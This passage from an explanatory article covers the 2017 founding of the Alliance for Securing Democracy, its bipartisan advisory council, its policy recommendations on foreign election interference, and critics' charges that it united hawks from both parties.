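# The founding of the Alliance for Securing Democracy in 2017 and its bipartisan advisory council

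## Why the Alliance was founded and how it was set up

The Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD) was a Washington programme that studied how Russia and other states interfere in the politics of democracies, and worked on ways to counter this interference. Foreign interference here means covert or deceptive action by a state to affect another country's politics, for instance through hacking, disinformation or hidden money. The German Marshall Fund (GMF), a think tank on relations between the United States and Europe, launched the Alliance on 11 July 2017. A Democrat, Laura Rosenberger, and a Republican, Jamie Fly, ran it, and a council of twelve former officials and public figures advised them. The US arm of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue absorbed the Alliance on 1 January 2026.

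The Alliance was a response to the 2016 US presidential election. Six months before the launch, US intelligence agencies had publicly reported that Russia tried to influence the election, and the founders started from that finding.

### What the agencies judged in January 2017

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the agencies' declassified assessment, dated 6 January 2017, with a short note on method as *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017). The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) drafted the assessment together with the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

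All three judged with high confidence that Russian President Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign aimed at the election. Its goals, they wrote, were to undermine public faith in the US democratic process, to denigrate Democratic candidate Hillary Clinton, and to harm her chances of winning and her possible presidency. They were equally confident that Putin and the Russian government had developed a clear preference for Donald Trump.

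The agencies also went beyond saying that Putin and his government preferred Trump, judging that they "aspired to help" his chances when they could by discrediting Clinton. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this judgement, while the NSA had only moderate confidence. In intelligence writing, a confidence level describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are, not how likely the judgement is to be true. The NSA therefore agreed with the judgement but thought the support for it was weaker.

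The agencies said Russia combined secret and open methods. Russian intelligence got into the Democratic National Committee's networks in July 2015 and stayed there until at least June 2016. Russian military intelligence, the GRU, then released stolen material through the online persona Guccifer 2.0, the website DCLeaks.com and WikiLeaks. State media and paid "trolls" openly pushed Moscow's messages. Russian intelligence also gained access to parts of several state or local electoral boards, though the Department of Homeland Security assessed that the types of systems the Russians reached were not used to count votes.

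The agencies did not judge whether any of this changed the result. They predicted that Moscow would apply what it had learned to future influence efforts worldwide, including against the elections of US allies.

### How those judgements have held up

Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated until 2019, also concluded that Russia had interfered, but did not establish that the Trump campaign had conspired with the Russian government. The Senate Intelligence Committee found interference too. According to PBS News' *Senate panel finds Russia interfered in the 2016 U.S. election* (2020), the committee's August 2020 report deliberately left open whether there was enough evidence of collusion, and readers of each party could draw their own conclusions.

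The most detailed challenge came from inside the CIA. In May 2025 the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered a review of how analysts had produced the most highly classified version of the assessment. The resulting *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) criticizes the process. The CIA's main authors had less than a week to write the draft and less than two days to coordinate it with colleagues elsewhere. The heads of the intelligence agencies were unusually involved. They also attached a two-page summary of the Steele dossier, a set of unsubstantiated claims about Trump and Russia, despite objections from the authors and senior CIA managers.

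The reviewers mainly criticised the "aspired" judgement. It relied on a single highly classified CIA report and left out credible reporting that suggested Putin was more ambivalent about who won. The reviewers thought the NSA's moderate confidence fitted the evidence better than the CIA and FBI's high confidence. But for the goals of undermining faith in the process and denigrating Clinton, they noted several high-quality sources and recorded that everyone at the one coordination meeting had been comfortable with high confidence. They called the overall assessment "defensible".

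The Japan Times reported that the reviewers had found no reason to retract even the claim about helping Trump, and that Ratcliffe did not mention this when he released the document. Trump has called Russian election interference "a total hoax". The researcher Renée DiResta (2025), in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, pointed out that the audit was narrow and focused mainly on one sentence, and accused Ratcliffe of encouraging people to rewrite history around it.

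The fight over the 2016 findings continued through 2026. The blogger Alex Mark (2026), in *House report tears into Obama-era Russia assessment*, publicised a House report that accuses John Brennan, the CIA director in 2016, of pushing questionable intelligence. Mark's post is a weak source, and the CIA's own review is far better, but the two overlap on Brennan's part in the process. A White House release in July 2026 has no bearing on the 2016 findings. It dealt with China and the 2020 election, as David DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump stretches declassified China intelligence into broader 2020 election claims*.

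Federal prosecutors in Florida have been looking into whether the officials who investigated Trump over the past decade conspired against him. They summoned Brennan before a grand jury, according to ABC News' *Ex-CIA Director John Brennan issued subpoena in Trump "grand conspiracy" investigation* (2026). A separate inquiry in Washington concerns whether he lied to Congress in 2023, which he denies. The prosecutor leading the Florida case quit in September, and the district's US attorney followed in November, according to CBS News' *Top DOJ official resigns amid questions surrounding "grand conspiracy" probe* (2026). Harry Litman, a legal commentator and fierce critic of the case, wrote on 20 November in *The Grand Conspiracy's Grand Collapse* (2026) that it had yet to produce a charge establishing the conspiracy.

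No serious review has overturned the finding that Russia ran a campaign against the 2016 election, but the claim that Putin wanted to help Trump win is less well supported than the CIA and the FBI first said. The Alliance needed only the finding about the campaign. Its founders told alumni of the German Marshall Fund's leadership programmes, on a call the Fund wrote up as *The Game Has Changed*, that Putin has no allegiance to any foreign political party. On that view, it was important to study Russia's methods, and it did not much matter whom they had favoured in 2016.

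### The host and the mission

A purely American project would have covered only some of Moscow's activity if Moscow tried the same methods on US allies. GMF already worked on both sides of the Atlantic. The West German government had endowed it in 1972 to mark 25 years since the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that helped rebuild western Europe after the Second World War. GMF already had a body of research on Russia, and Rosenberger and Fly were both senior fellows there. Its president, Karen Donfried, linked the new project to GMF's history in the German Marshall Fund's launch announcement, *'Alliance for Securing Democracy' Launches at GMF*, and spoke of "a united transatlantic front against democratic subversion".

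GMF also pointed to upcoming elections in Germany and Italy and to the 2018 US midterms, and argued that governments urgently needed to understand how Russia's tactics were changing.

GMF gave the Alliance the mission of developing strategies to "defend against, deter, and raise the costs on" efforts by Russia and others to undermine democracy. Defence means making an operation less likely to work. On the alumni call, the founders gave the example of Emmanuel Macron's French presidential campaign, which set up dummy accounts full of fake data for Russian hackers to steal. By GMF's account, this made later leaks much less damaging. Deterrence means persuading the other side not to try, and raising costs means punishing a state that tries anyway. Those two tasks fall mostly to governments, so the Alliance, as a think tank, could only propose how to carry them out.

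The Alliance first planned to study three tools: disinformation, financial influence and cyberattacks. The list soon grew, and on the alumni call the founders also spoke of attacks on the voting process and critical infrastructure, support for extremist parties, and economic coercion by states. They described Russia as a declining power that gains relative strength by using inexpensive methods to weaken others. They cited a 2013 article by the Russian general Valery Gerasimov, who expected future wars to use four non-military methods for every military one.

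Rosenberger promised four kinds of work at the launch:

- a united front with European and other democratic partners
- public documentation and exposure of Putin's efforts to subvert democracy in the United States and Europe
- analysis of such efforts by Russia and by other states
- a shared "playbook" of countermeasures for democracies to use

Fly added that the Alliance would seek support from companies, civil society and members of both US parties. The founders wanted a platform and repository of information on Russian political influence that analysts on both continents could use, according to Josh Rogin's Washington Post report, excerpted in Democracy Digest's *Alliance for Securing Democracy will counter information warfare*.

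Publicly exposing influence operations was the most delicate item on the list, because it requires deciding which accounts and outlets belong to an operation, and a mistake means accusing people who are only voicing an opinion. The founders seem to have understood this danger, at least in principle. On the alumni call they said the best answer to disinformation was open debate and teaching people to recognise reputable news, and that suppressing dissent would be a grave mistake.

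### Rosenberger and Fly

Rosenberger, the director, came from the State Department, which she had joined as a presidential management fellow. Most of her work there concerned Asia, including North Korea's nuclear programme and relations with China. At the National Security Council, the White House's foreign policy staff, she was director for China and Korea and managed the Deputies Committee, where senior officials from across the government settle policy. She advised Tony Blinken at the White House and was his chief of staff when he was deputy secretary of state. In 2016 she advised Clinton's presidential campaign on foreign policy and coordinated its national security policies and messaging.

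Fly had worked in the George W. Bush administration, first in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2005 to 2008 and then at the National Security Council until 2009. In both jobs he worked on the spread of missiles and of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In early 2009 he became the first executive director of the Foreign Policy Initiative, a policy group whose board included William Kristol, later a member of the Alliance's council. From 2013 to 2017 he was counsellor on foreign and national security affairs to Marco Rubio, a Republican senator from Florida, and advised Rubio's presidential campaign.

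Judging by the career summaries GMF published, neither of them was a Russia specialist. They knew how the US government makes security policy, and between them they could speak to people in both parties. The Alliance could turn to its council for knowledge of Russia and Europe.

Rosenberger was formally responsible, but she and Fly led jointly in practice. GMF named her director and described Fly as part of a "bipartisan team" with her. Rogin wrote that they both led the staff day to day, and GMF later called them both "founding partners".

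At the launch, Rosenberger was blunter than Fly. "Russia is waging a war on us," she told Rogin, with weapons unlike those Americans were used to, and she wanted to work more closely with European allies who faced the same threat. "War" was the Alliance's own, stronger term, since the intelligence agencies had written of an "influence campaign" in January. Fly said that finding out what happened in 2016 was important but that protecting future elections was more so. This was a sensible position for a Republican in July 2017, because nobody in the party had to reargue Trump's victory to support it.

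Fly spoke more frankly on the alumni call, saying that many Republicans doubted that Russia had anything to do with the 2016 election, and that many would not have backed countermeasures even if they believed it. He feared that Congress and the media might still be arguing over 2016 in 2018 or even 2020, with nothing done to prevent a repeat; the argument has continued past 2020.

### The money

The Alliance was a programme inside GMF, and its grants went to GMF. The best-documented early grant came from the Hewlett Foundation, a large private foundation in California. Hewlett's grant record, *German Marshall Fund of the United States*, shows $600,000 over 24 months for the Alliance's "startup phase". Hewlett awarded the grant on 26 January 2018, more than six months after the launch, so other money presumably funded the Alliance's first half-year. The record also lists two further grants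 to GMF for the Alliance.

Democracy Fund, a Washington grant-maker, also funded the Alliance. Democracy Fund's *The German Marshall Fund of the United States* describes the grant as "continued support" for finding the best ways to push back on foreign threats to the US political system, which implies at least one earlier grant. GMF's write-up of the alumni call ends by crediting NATO's Public Diplomacy Division with supporting the write-up, but this is not evidence that the division funded the Alliance.

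In a statement accompanying its list of major supporters for the 2023 fiscal year, the Alliance for Securing Democracy said that its income came mainly from foundations and individual donors and that it took no money from social media companies. It was right to have this rule, because its founders had argued on the alumni call that the companies' interests ran against the public's. By the founders' figure, about a fifth of Twitter's users were bots, and deleting them would have shrunk the company's user base.

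The 2023 list, however, leaves out donors who preferred not to be named, so an outsider could not use it to identify all the backers or work out how much of the budget came from unnamed donors. The statement about social media companies also does not rule out a gift from someone who grew rich at one.

### A parallel project at Harvard

On 18 July 2017, a week after the Alliance's launch, the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School started a similar project, the Defending Digital Democracy Project. Axios' *Robby Mook, Matt Rhoades work to protect voting from cyberattack* (2017) announced it the same day. Mook and Rhoades led the project with Eric Rosenbach. Mook had managed Clinton's 2016 campaign, Rhoades had managed the Republican Mitt Romney's 2012 campaign, and Rosenbach had been chief of staff to the secretary of defense under Obama.

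Harvard's project was the more practical of the two. Its plans, set out in the Belfer Center's *Defending Digital Democracy Project Aims to Protect Election Integrity*, centred on the people who run campaigns and elections, and included cybersecurity playbooks and ways to share information about threats. It shared some of the Alliance's broader aims, such as developing strategies to deter hostile states, but had no equivalent to the Alliance's plan to publicly document Russian operations across Europe and the United States. Harvard's team also included Facebook's chief security officer and Google's director of information security, who could bring technical knowledge that a foreign policy think tank lacked.

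Both projects paired a veteran of Clinton's 2016 campaign with a Republican who had worked for a candidate other than Trump.

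## The advisory council, its members and what they did

The Alliance's advisory council was also bipartisan. The German Marshall Fund listed all twelve members' surnames directly under the headline of its launch announcement, before describing what the Alliance would do.

| Member | Main past office | Position in July 2017 | Had served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Chertoff | Secretary of homeland security, 2005–09 | Co-founder, Chertoff Group (security consultancy) | Republicans |
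| David Kramer | Assistant secretary of state for democracy, human rights and labor | Senior fellow, Florida International University | Republicans |
| William Kristol | Chief of staff to Vice President Dan Quayle | Editor at large, The Weekly Standard | Republicans |
| Mike Rogers | Chairman, House Intelligence Committee | CNN commentator and adviser to AT&T | Republicans |
| Kori Schake | Senior policy adviser, 2008 McCain–Palin campaign | Research fellow, Hoover Institution | Republicans |
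| Michael McFaul | Ambassador to Russia, 2012–14 | Professor, Stanford University | Democrats |
| Julie Smith | Deputy national security adviser to Vice President Joe Biden | Senior fellow, Center for a New American Security | Democrats |
| Jake Sullivan | National security adviser to Biden as vice president | Senior fellow, Carnegie Endowment | Democrats |
| Nicole Wong | Deputy US chief technology officer | Adviser to several technology and policy bodies | Democrats |
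| Michael Morell | Acting CIA director, 2011 and 2012–13 | Senior counselor, Beacon Global Strategies (consultancy) | Career official |
| James Stavridis | NATO's supreme commander in Europe, 2009–13 | Dean, Fletcher School, Tufts University | Career officer |
| Toomas Hendrik Ilves | President of Estonia, elected 2006 and 2011 | Visiting fellow, Hoover Institution | Foreign head of state |

Five members had worked for Republican administrations or campaigns, or had sat in Congress as Republicans, and four had worked for Democrats. Morell had made his career in the CIA and Stavridis in the Navy. Ilves was the only European.

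A different rule would change the party count slightly. Chertoff served George W. Bush, but in September 2016 The Intercept's *Hillary Clinton's National Security Advisors Are a Who's Who of the Warfare State* listed him in the group advising Clinton. A party count also does not answer the charge in The Nation's *Our Russia Fixation Is Devolving Into an Assault on Political Discourse* that the Alliance united hawks from both parties.

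Rosenberger and Fly were not Russia specialists, but the council added that expertise. McFaul had run Russia policy at the National Security Council before he became ambassador to Russia, and Kramer had been a deputy assistant secretary of state for Europe and Eurasia. Smith had directed European and NATO policy at the Pentagon. Ilves had been president of Estonia, which borders Russia. Morell and Rogers knew the intelligence agencies, and Chertoff knew domestic security.

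The council had little expertise in technology. Wong had worked at two technology companies, but as a lawyer: she had been a deputy general counsel at Google and Twitter's legal director for products. Ilves had held several European appointments in information technology. None of the twelve biographies shows a career spent measuring behaviour on social media, running elections or tracing illicit money. These were serious gaps, since the Alliance planned to study disinformation and financial influence, and its first public tool depended on picking the right Twitter accounts.

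Several members also worked in the security business. The Intercept pointed out that Chertoff had promoted full-body scanners in dozens of interviews in 2010 while his firm was working for a company that made them. GMF disclosed his firm and the other members' main business ties in its biographies.

### Later members

Rick Ledgett, deputy director of the NSA from January 2014 to April 2017, joined within the first year. *Policy Blueprint for Countering Authoritarian Interference in Democracies* (Fly, Rosenberger and Salvo, 2018), the Alliance's main policy report, lists him as a member in June 2018. He was deputy director when the NSA had only moderate confidence in the judgement that Putin had tried to help Trump, though this does not reveal his own view. With Ledgett, the council had thirteen members, three of them career officials.

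It is less clear whether John Podesta joined. He chaired Clinton's 2016 campaign, and WikiLeaks published his stolen emails. LittleSis, an online database of connections between powerful people, lists him as an "advisor" to the Alliance but gives no date or source. He is missing from the launch announcement, from the June 2018 list and from the German Marshall Fund's undated list of thirteen. If he joined, he probably did so after June 2018.

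### What the council could and could not do

An advisory council can advise staff, introduce them to useful people, appear in public and give a new organisation credibility through its members' reputations, but it normally cannot hire or dismiss staff, spend money or block a publication.

At the launch, GMF wrote that the council would "inform" the Alliance and that Rosenberger would "direct" it, and the staff still used "informed by" a year later. This wording does not support some online accounts, which describe the council as having governed the Alliance. GMF, a non-profit organisation with its own board of trustees, was legally responsible for the Alliance. According to Fly and colleagues, council members contributed "in their individual capacities", so their participation did not commit their employers.

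At the launch, Morell told Josh Rogin of The Washington Post that, ideally, a national commission would investigate what Russia had done, and that the Alliance would do some of that commission's work.

The obvious model was the 9/11 Commission, which Congress created in November 2002. The president and congressional leaders appointed its ten members, no more than five of whom could come from one party. The commissioners could hold hearings, take sworn testimony and request information directly from government agencies. They could also subpoena witnesses and documents if the chair and vice chair agreed or six members voted for it, and a federal court could enforce the subpoenas.

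The Alliance's council had none of these powers. Like a commission, the Alliance could recommend new laws and policies, but nobody was obliged to answer its questions or give it evidence, and a former CIA chief has no right to publish what the CIA knows. Fly and colleagues therefore relied heavily on official work for their account of 2016: the intelligence agencies' assessment, the Senate Intelligence Committee's investigation, and Mueller's indictment of the Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans online. The Alliance added what it had seen on Twitter.

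In May 2018 Chertoff and Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, announced the Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity, according to Roll Call's *Former NATO, DHS Officials Launch Election Interference Commission* (2018). Chertoff helped to lead the commission, which was also a private body without legal powers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy evidently still saw a need for an official commission, since its experts later joined the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, in urging President Biden to set up a bipartisan presidential commission on trust in elections.

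### Morell and Rogers on deterrence

The best-known joint writing by council members is an article that Morell and Rogers published in The Washington Post in December 2017. The Press Democrat also ran it, under the title *Russian cyberattacks never stopped*. They argued that the United States had failed to deter Russia, because Russia was still using social media to weaken the country more than a year after the 2016 election. They wrote that deterrence requires a country to stop its adversaries from achieving their aims and to impose significant penalties on them. They thought the United States had done neither, and that the sanctions imposed after 2016 were too weak.

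Most of their evidence about the United States came from Twitter accounts the Alliance was tracking. In a single week, they wrote, Moscow had used these accounts to discredit the FBI, attack ABC News over an erroneous report about Trump, and warn of violence by immigrants. They added that Russian operatives had often targeted Republicans who criticised Trump, including Senators Jeff Flake and Bob Corker. They also cited Alliance research on China's use of a messaging app to spread false stories in Taiwan, and predicted that other countries would use the same methods against Americans.

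Morell and Rogers claimed more than the Twitter data could show. When the coffee-machine maker Keurig pulled its advertising from Sean Hannity's Fox News show, #boycottkeurig was the most used hashtag for two days among the accounts that the Alliance's Hamilton 68 dashboard tracked. Morell and Rogers called this "a Russian attack on a U.S. company". But many Americans were angry with Keurig, and a hashtag's popularity among those accounts does not show who started it or whether Moscow ordered anyone to spread it. Readers could not check the accounts because the Alliance kept the list secret.

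The article drew attention to the Alliance's subject. CBS News' *U.S. not doing enough to defend against Russian meddling* reported that Morell discussed it on television and called for political messages on social media to follow the same rules as those on television, on radio and in print. He was already the network's senior national security contributor. PBS's *Russia's interference operations aren't over. What's at risk for U.S. democracy* opened with the article and had Rosenberger as a guest.

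Readers may not have known that the two men were advising the group whose data they cited. The author note in The Press Democrat lists their former government posts but not their seats on the council.

### The launch of the Blueprint

On 26 June 2018 the Alliance released its Policy Blueprint at the Capitol Visitor Center in Washington. The Alliance's transcript of the event, *Policy Blueprint for Countering Authoritarian Interference in Democracies* (2018), is the fullest public record of council members at work. Morell moderated two panels. Chertoff spoke on one with Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota and the only serving politician among the speakers. Fly, Rosenberger and their deputy, David Salvo, used the other to present the report.

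Morell asked whether the US government was organised to deal with foreign interference. Chertoff said it was not, for two reasons. Since the end of the Cold War, officials had stopped treating information operations as a relevant problem. The government was also uncomfortable about fighting over ideas at home, where rules limit what agencies may spend on persuading the public. During the Cold War it had run coordinated information work abroad, through bodies such as the broadcaster Voice of America, but never wanted to do the same inside the United States. Chertoff thought this had left "a gap in our security".

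He did not propose to fill it with government propaganda. He wanted better protection for voting machines, voter registration databases and the systems that count and transmit results. He also wanted limits on impersonation, political advertising bought by foreign governments and networks of automated accounts, but said the First Amendment protected Americans' right to say things that were offensive or wrong. He thought the hardest task was repairing the country's own divisions, since the Russians could not have sown dissension without "fertile ground". He suggested that comedy writers should mock Russian propaganda.

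Morell saw a different organisational failure. He said that foreign intelligence analysts did not look at American social media, and that the counterintelligence officers who did look at it shared little with colleagues. He compared this with the split between foreign and domestic intelligence before the 11 September 2001 attacks.

### What the Blueprint recommended

Fly and colleagues proposed two new offices to deal with this. A foreign interference coordinator at the National Security Council would coordinate policy across the government and have the authority to assign tasks to agencies. A "hybrid threat center" under the director of national intelligence would put specialists in hacking, finance and disinformation in one place so they could see how a foreign state combined its methods. Morell liked the idea of the center because the government had created the National Counterterrorism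 Center to close a similar gap after 2001.

The centre was also the riskiest proposal. It would track influence operations inside the United States as well as abroad, and the report called on Congress and the agencies to "resolve the existing legal limitations" on monitoring disinformation. Fly and colleagues admitted that it is often hard to tell who is behind an account, so they wanted strict congressional oversight and regular reports on privacy. Oversight would help, but an intelligence agency's mistake about an American's account would be more serious than a think tank's.

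Another proposal came from a problem Salvo had seen at the State Department in 2016. A Democratic administration had to respond to an operation that seemed to favour a Republican, and anything it said could look like an attempt to help its own candidate. The report recommended a law requiring every administration to tell Congress about attacks on election systems and campaigns, with a low threshold for reporting. Disclosure would then be routine, and officials would be less likely to be accused of trying to swing the result. The report also called on parties and candidates to pledge not to use hacked material against each other.

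The other main recommendations were:

- **Elections:** voting machines that produce a paper ballot the voter can check, audits after each election, and security clearances for the state officials in charge of election security
- **Money:** disclosure of a company's real owners when it is formed, a Treasury database of international money transfers through the United States, and disclosure of who pays for online political advertisements
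- **Punishment:** a public presidential warning that interference will have consequences, wider sanctions, and cyber operations against attackers where appropriate
- **Europe:** a joint NATO–EU task force, and EU sanctions that come up for renewal every twelve months instead of every six, so that a single member state has fewer chances to block them
- **Technology and media:** labels on automated accounts, more openness to outside researchers, and more care by journalists with leaked documents and anonymous social media accounts

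Much of this was practical, and some of it already had support from both parties in Congress. On Chertoff's point about persuasion at home, the authors gave most of the work to schools, local news organisations and civil society, and limited the government's role largely to funding and public awareness campaigns.

The staff did most of the later promotion. Rosenberger, Fly and Salvo briefed congressional aides in September, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Congressional Staff Salon Series* (2018). The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Mueller Hearings* (2019) restated several recommendations the day after Mueller testified to Congress. The Alliance also kept asking for the coordinator. When Shelby Pierson took charge of intelligence on election security, Jessica Brandt, the Alliance's head of policy, welcomed the appointment but said the White House still needed someone to coordinate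 the whole government.

### How far the council shaped the work

In the Blueprint, Fly and colleagues thank the council's members for "extensive feedback" on the analysis and recommendations, which is the clearest evidence that the council reviewed the Alliance's research. At the Capitol, Rosenberger also mentioned that she and Morell had often discussed whether the government was properly organised. Morell called the report "the single best document I've seen on the problem", but his verdict was not independent because he belonged to the council that had endorsed it.

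The report is presented as the council's "consensus", but a footnote explains that members supported its goals, direction and judgments, but not necessarily every finding and recommendation. The report records no dissents, so readers cannot tell whether, for example, Wong had doubts about labelling automated accounts or Ilves about the plans for the EU.

GMF does not appear to have published minutes, meeting dates or attendance for the council, or to have explained how it chose the members or whether it paid them. The only known joint statement by the whole council is its endorsement of the Blueprint. It is unknown whether any member examined the method or the list of accounts behind Hamilton 68 before the tool went online, three weeks after the Alliance launched.

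The Alliance for Securing Democracy later assembled a separate task force, led by former senior officials Eric Edelman and Avril Haines, for a national strategy on competing with autocracies. Council members Morell, Schake and Sullivan joined the task force, but the council as a body did not sign the strategy.

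## The dispute over whether the council was bipartisan

The founders regarded working with both parties as part of the defence against foreign interference. At the June 2018 launch of Fly and colleagues' Blueprint, Rosenberger argued that such interference works largely by setting Americans against each other, so it was "strategic" to respond together. Chertoff said that if Russia can make people on opposite sides of an issue angrier, the United States finds it harder to act as one. Morell thought this had already happened, and could think of no other time when an attack by another nation had divided Americans instead of uniting them.

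Klobuchar appealed to Republicans' self-interest by recalling Rubio's warning that their party could be the next target and saying that Russian activity in 2016 had hurt him in the Republican primary. Fly, Rubio's former adviser, said that Mueller had described social media manipulation aimed at Rubio and Ted Cruz, but that there was no evidence it had affected the outcome.

Fly also wanted Republicans involved because he thought Congress and the president would do little while so many people on the right doubted that Russia had interfered. He used to tell Republican friends that they could believe Trump had won fairly, without colluding with anyone, and still worry about Russia. By this reasoning, the Alliance most needed to persuade Trump's voters.

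### Greenwald's case

The journalist Glenn Greenwald made the best-known attack on the Alliance on 17 July 2017, six days after its launch. He argued in The Intercept, which he co-founded, that the group united the Democratic foreign policy establishment with neoconservatives. Neoconservatives favour using American power, including force, to spread democracy, and many people associate them with the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

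Greenwald started with Fly. In 2010 Fly and Kristol wrote in The Weekly Standard, a conservative magazine, that changing Iran's thinking about its nuclear programme required "a serious debate about the military option", and that Congress should explore authorising force. In 2012 they asked whether it was time for the president to request that authorisation. Greenwald described this as urging aggressive war. Fly and Kristol explicitly asked for a debate and a vote, but people who press for an authorisation of force twice in two years are usually at least willing to see it used.

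Greenwald then turned to the council, where Sullivan, Morell and McFaul sat alongside Chertoff, Rogers and Kristol. Democrats often defended such partnerships as a temporary way to stop Trump. Greenwald called this a pretext, because he thought the two camps had agreed on most things before anyone took Trump's candidacy seriously. Clinton had voted for the Iraq war, supported arming Syrian rebels and compared Putin to Hitler. The diplomat Victoria Nuland had advised Vice President Dick Cheney and then worked in Obama's State Department. Greenwald admitted that the camps still had differences over the Iran nuclear deal, the Iraq war and torture, but dismissed them as mostly "relics of past debates".

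He concluded that Democrats were restoring the reputations of people whom the Iraq war had discredited, and that these people would keep their regained influence after Trump left office. This exaggerates how much a seat on the council helped them. Rogers, Chertoff and Kristol already had prominent jobs in the media or consulting, and none of them needed the Alliance to be heard in Washington.

### Carden and vanden Heuvel

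Two days before Greenwald, James Carden had made much of the same argument in *Neocons Enlist in Anti-Trump #Resistance*. Carden, a former State Department adviser on Russia policy, noted that the Foreign Policy Initiative, which Fly had once run, was closing down. Some of its donors were reconsidering where to put their money now that Trump was in power. Carden saw the Alliance as one of several new homes for neoconservatives, along with newspapers and other think tanks. He also named several people in Trump's administration whom he considered neoconservatives, including the national security adviser, H. R. McMaster. If he was right, neoconservatives did not need Democrats' help to get back into power.

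Katrina vanden Heuvel, editor of The Nation, built on Greenwald's article in a column of 8 August. The office of Rep. Ro Khanna, a Democrat whom she praised, reposted it as *The emerging unholy alliance between hawkish Democrats and neoconservatives* (2017). She focused more than Greenwald on what the Democratic side believed. She called its members the "indispensable-nation crowd", after their view of America's role in the world, and blamed them for early support for the Iraq war, Obama's troop surge in Afghanistan and the overthrow of Libya's government. She wanted progressives to develop their own foreign policy, as they had begun to do with economic policy.

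She also called the Alliance an updated version of the Project for the New American Century, which Kristol and the writer Robert Kagan founded in 1997 and which pushed for the invasion of Iraq. The comparison has not held up well. Kristol belonged to both groups, but the Alliance's main policy report recommended paper ballots, financial disclosure and better coordination in government, and its harshest proposals were sanctions and cyber operations.

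### The replies

Peter Beinart answered Greenwald in The Atlantic later the same week. He mentioned the Alliance only once, as a group that brought Clinton campaign veterans together with "neoconservatives" like Kristol, and did not defend its choice of members. He accepted part of the criticism, that Democrats had done real damage before by trying to sound tougher than Republicans. His example was Bill Clinton's 1992 attack on George H. W. Bush for leaving Saddam Hussein in power, which he said helped prepare the way for the Iraq war, a war Beinart had mistakenly supported.

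He objected that Greenwald and the activist Max Blumenthal had avoided the main question of how serious Russia's interference had been. He compared them to conservatives who deny climate change because they dislike the regulations it might justify. He argued that opponents of military intervention could propose their own ways to protect elections, such as treaties or a promise by the United States to limit its own cyberattacks abroad. Jeet Heer made a similar case in The New Republic. Heer agreed that hawks might exploit the Russia investigation, but thought the left had its own reasons to oppose Putin, including Moscow's ties to anti-immigrant parties in Europe.

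Greenwald replied to both men while guest-hosting The Intercept's podcast *Glenn Greenwald on the New Cold War*. He thanked them for arguing in good faith but objected to their articles' headlines. He said he doubted the intelligence agencies' claims because the government had published almost no evidence for them. Even if the claims were true, he thought the hacking was ordinary behaviour between states and not worth risking a new Cold War between two nuclear powers. He was alarmed that Beinart had found some merit in comparing the interference to Pearl Harbor.

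The complaint about evidence was fair in July 2017, but it became much weaker as Mueller and the Senate Intelligence Committee published their findings. The complaint about hawks is separate, because a critic could accept that Russia had interfered and still dislike the Alliance's association with hawks. *Beware the Blob* (Lynch and Malley, 2017) had warned progressives in February that careless opposition to Trump could strengthen traditional hawks, while also describing his dealings with Russia as "dubious".

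The dispute was also part of a larger argument on the left. In *Marriage of Convenience*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Quinta Jurecic (2017) wrote that the centre-left had grown fond of the FBI and the CIA because Trump attacked them, while the harder left still distrusted both. Some of the distrust went back to the Cold War. Younger critics had come to politics through the Iraq war, and many of them thought Democrats were using Russia to avoid asking why Clinton had lost. They resented the centre-left's new friendship with Republicans who had backed that war. Jurecic thought the centre-left's fondness for the agencies might end once real policy decisions were at stake, and considered a lasting shift the least likely outcome.

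### Party membership

The council had five members from the Republican side and four from the Democratic side, so it was bipartisan by party count. Greenwald and vanden Heuvel did not dispute this, and their argument depended on it.

Morell is the hardest member to classify by party. He had served presidents of both parties, but he endorsed Clinton in The New York Times in August 2016 and wrote that Putin had made Trump an unwitting agent of Russia. Counting him as a Democrat would make the two sides equal in number.

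The later careers of several members also suggest that the party labels were real. Sullivan became Biden's national security adviser in January 2021, and Smith became his ambassador to NATO later that year. Rogers ran for the Senate twice as a Republican.

### Foreign policy views

Greenwald's complaint about the council's narrow range of opinion was better founded. Both parties had people who wanted the United States to intervene less abroad. Among Republicans, they included supporters of Ron Paul, the former congressman and presidential candidate. Among Democrats, vanden Heuvel named Khanna and Representative Tulsi Gabbard, and Greenwald pointed to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had hired a critic of the neoconservatives as his foreign policy adviser. The council had no prominent member from either group. A member who shared their views might have questioned Morell and Rogers before they described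 a boycott of a coffee-machine maker as a Russian attack.

The members did not all think alike, and Greenwald was too quick to call their differences relics. Sullivan had helped open the secret talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, while Fly and Kristol were asking Congress to consider force. The deal was still in dispute when Greenwald wrote, and Trump withdrew from it ten months later.

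The claim that the two camps had agreed before Trump is weakest on Russia, the Alliance's main subject, because much of the Democrats' move towards the hawks there was recent. Greenwald himself listed years of Republican attacks on Obama for being soft on Putin, and recalled how Democrats had mocked Mitt Romney's warnings about Russia in 2012. Brookings' *Why it's hard to take Democrats seriously on Russia* adds that in the same year the Obama administration, with Clinton as secretary of state, opposed the Magnitsky Act, which punished Russian officials over the death in custody of the whistleblower Sergei Magnitsky. Congress passed it anyway, and Obama signed it reluctantly. Sullivan was then working for Clinton, and McFaul was ambassador in Moscow.

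Greenwald also used the word "neocon" too loosely. It fits Kristol and reasonably describes Fly, who ran a group Kristol had helped to found. It fits Chertoff poorly. He was running the Justice Department's criminal division on 11 September 2001 and became homeland security secretary two years after the invasion of Iraq, so his reputation comes from domestic counterterrorism. Mother Jones' *How Many Republican Heavyweights Does It Take to Tell Trump* (2016) listed him among former officials, separately from the "neoconservative brain trust". Rogers voted to authorise the Iraq war, as nearly all House Republicans did, and was a hawk on intelligence and security, but neither shows that he believed in spreading democracy by force.

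Carden applied the label more loosely, to Kramer and Schake, who had at least served in the Bush administration, and even to Morell, a career intelligence officer.

### Trump's supporters

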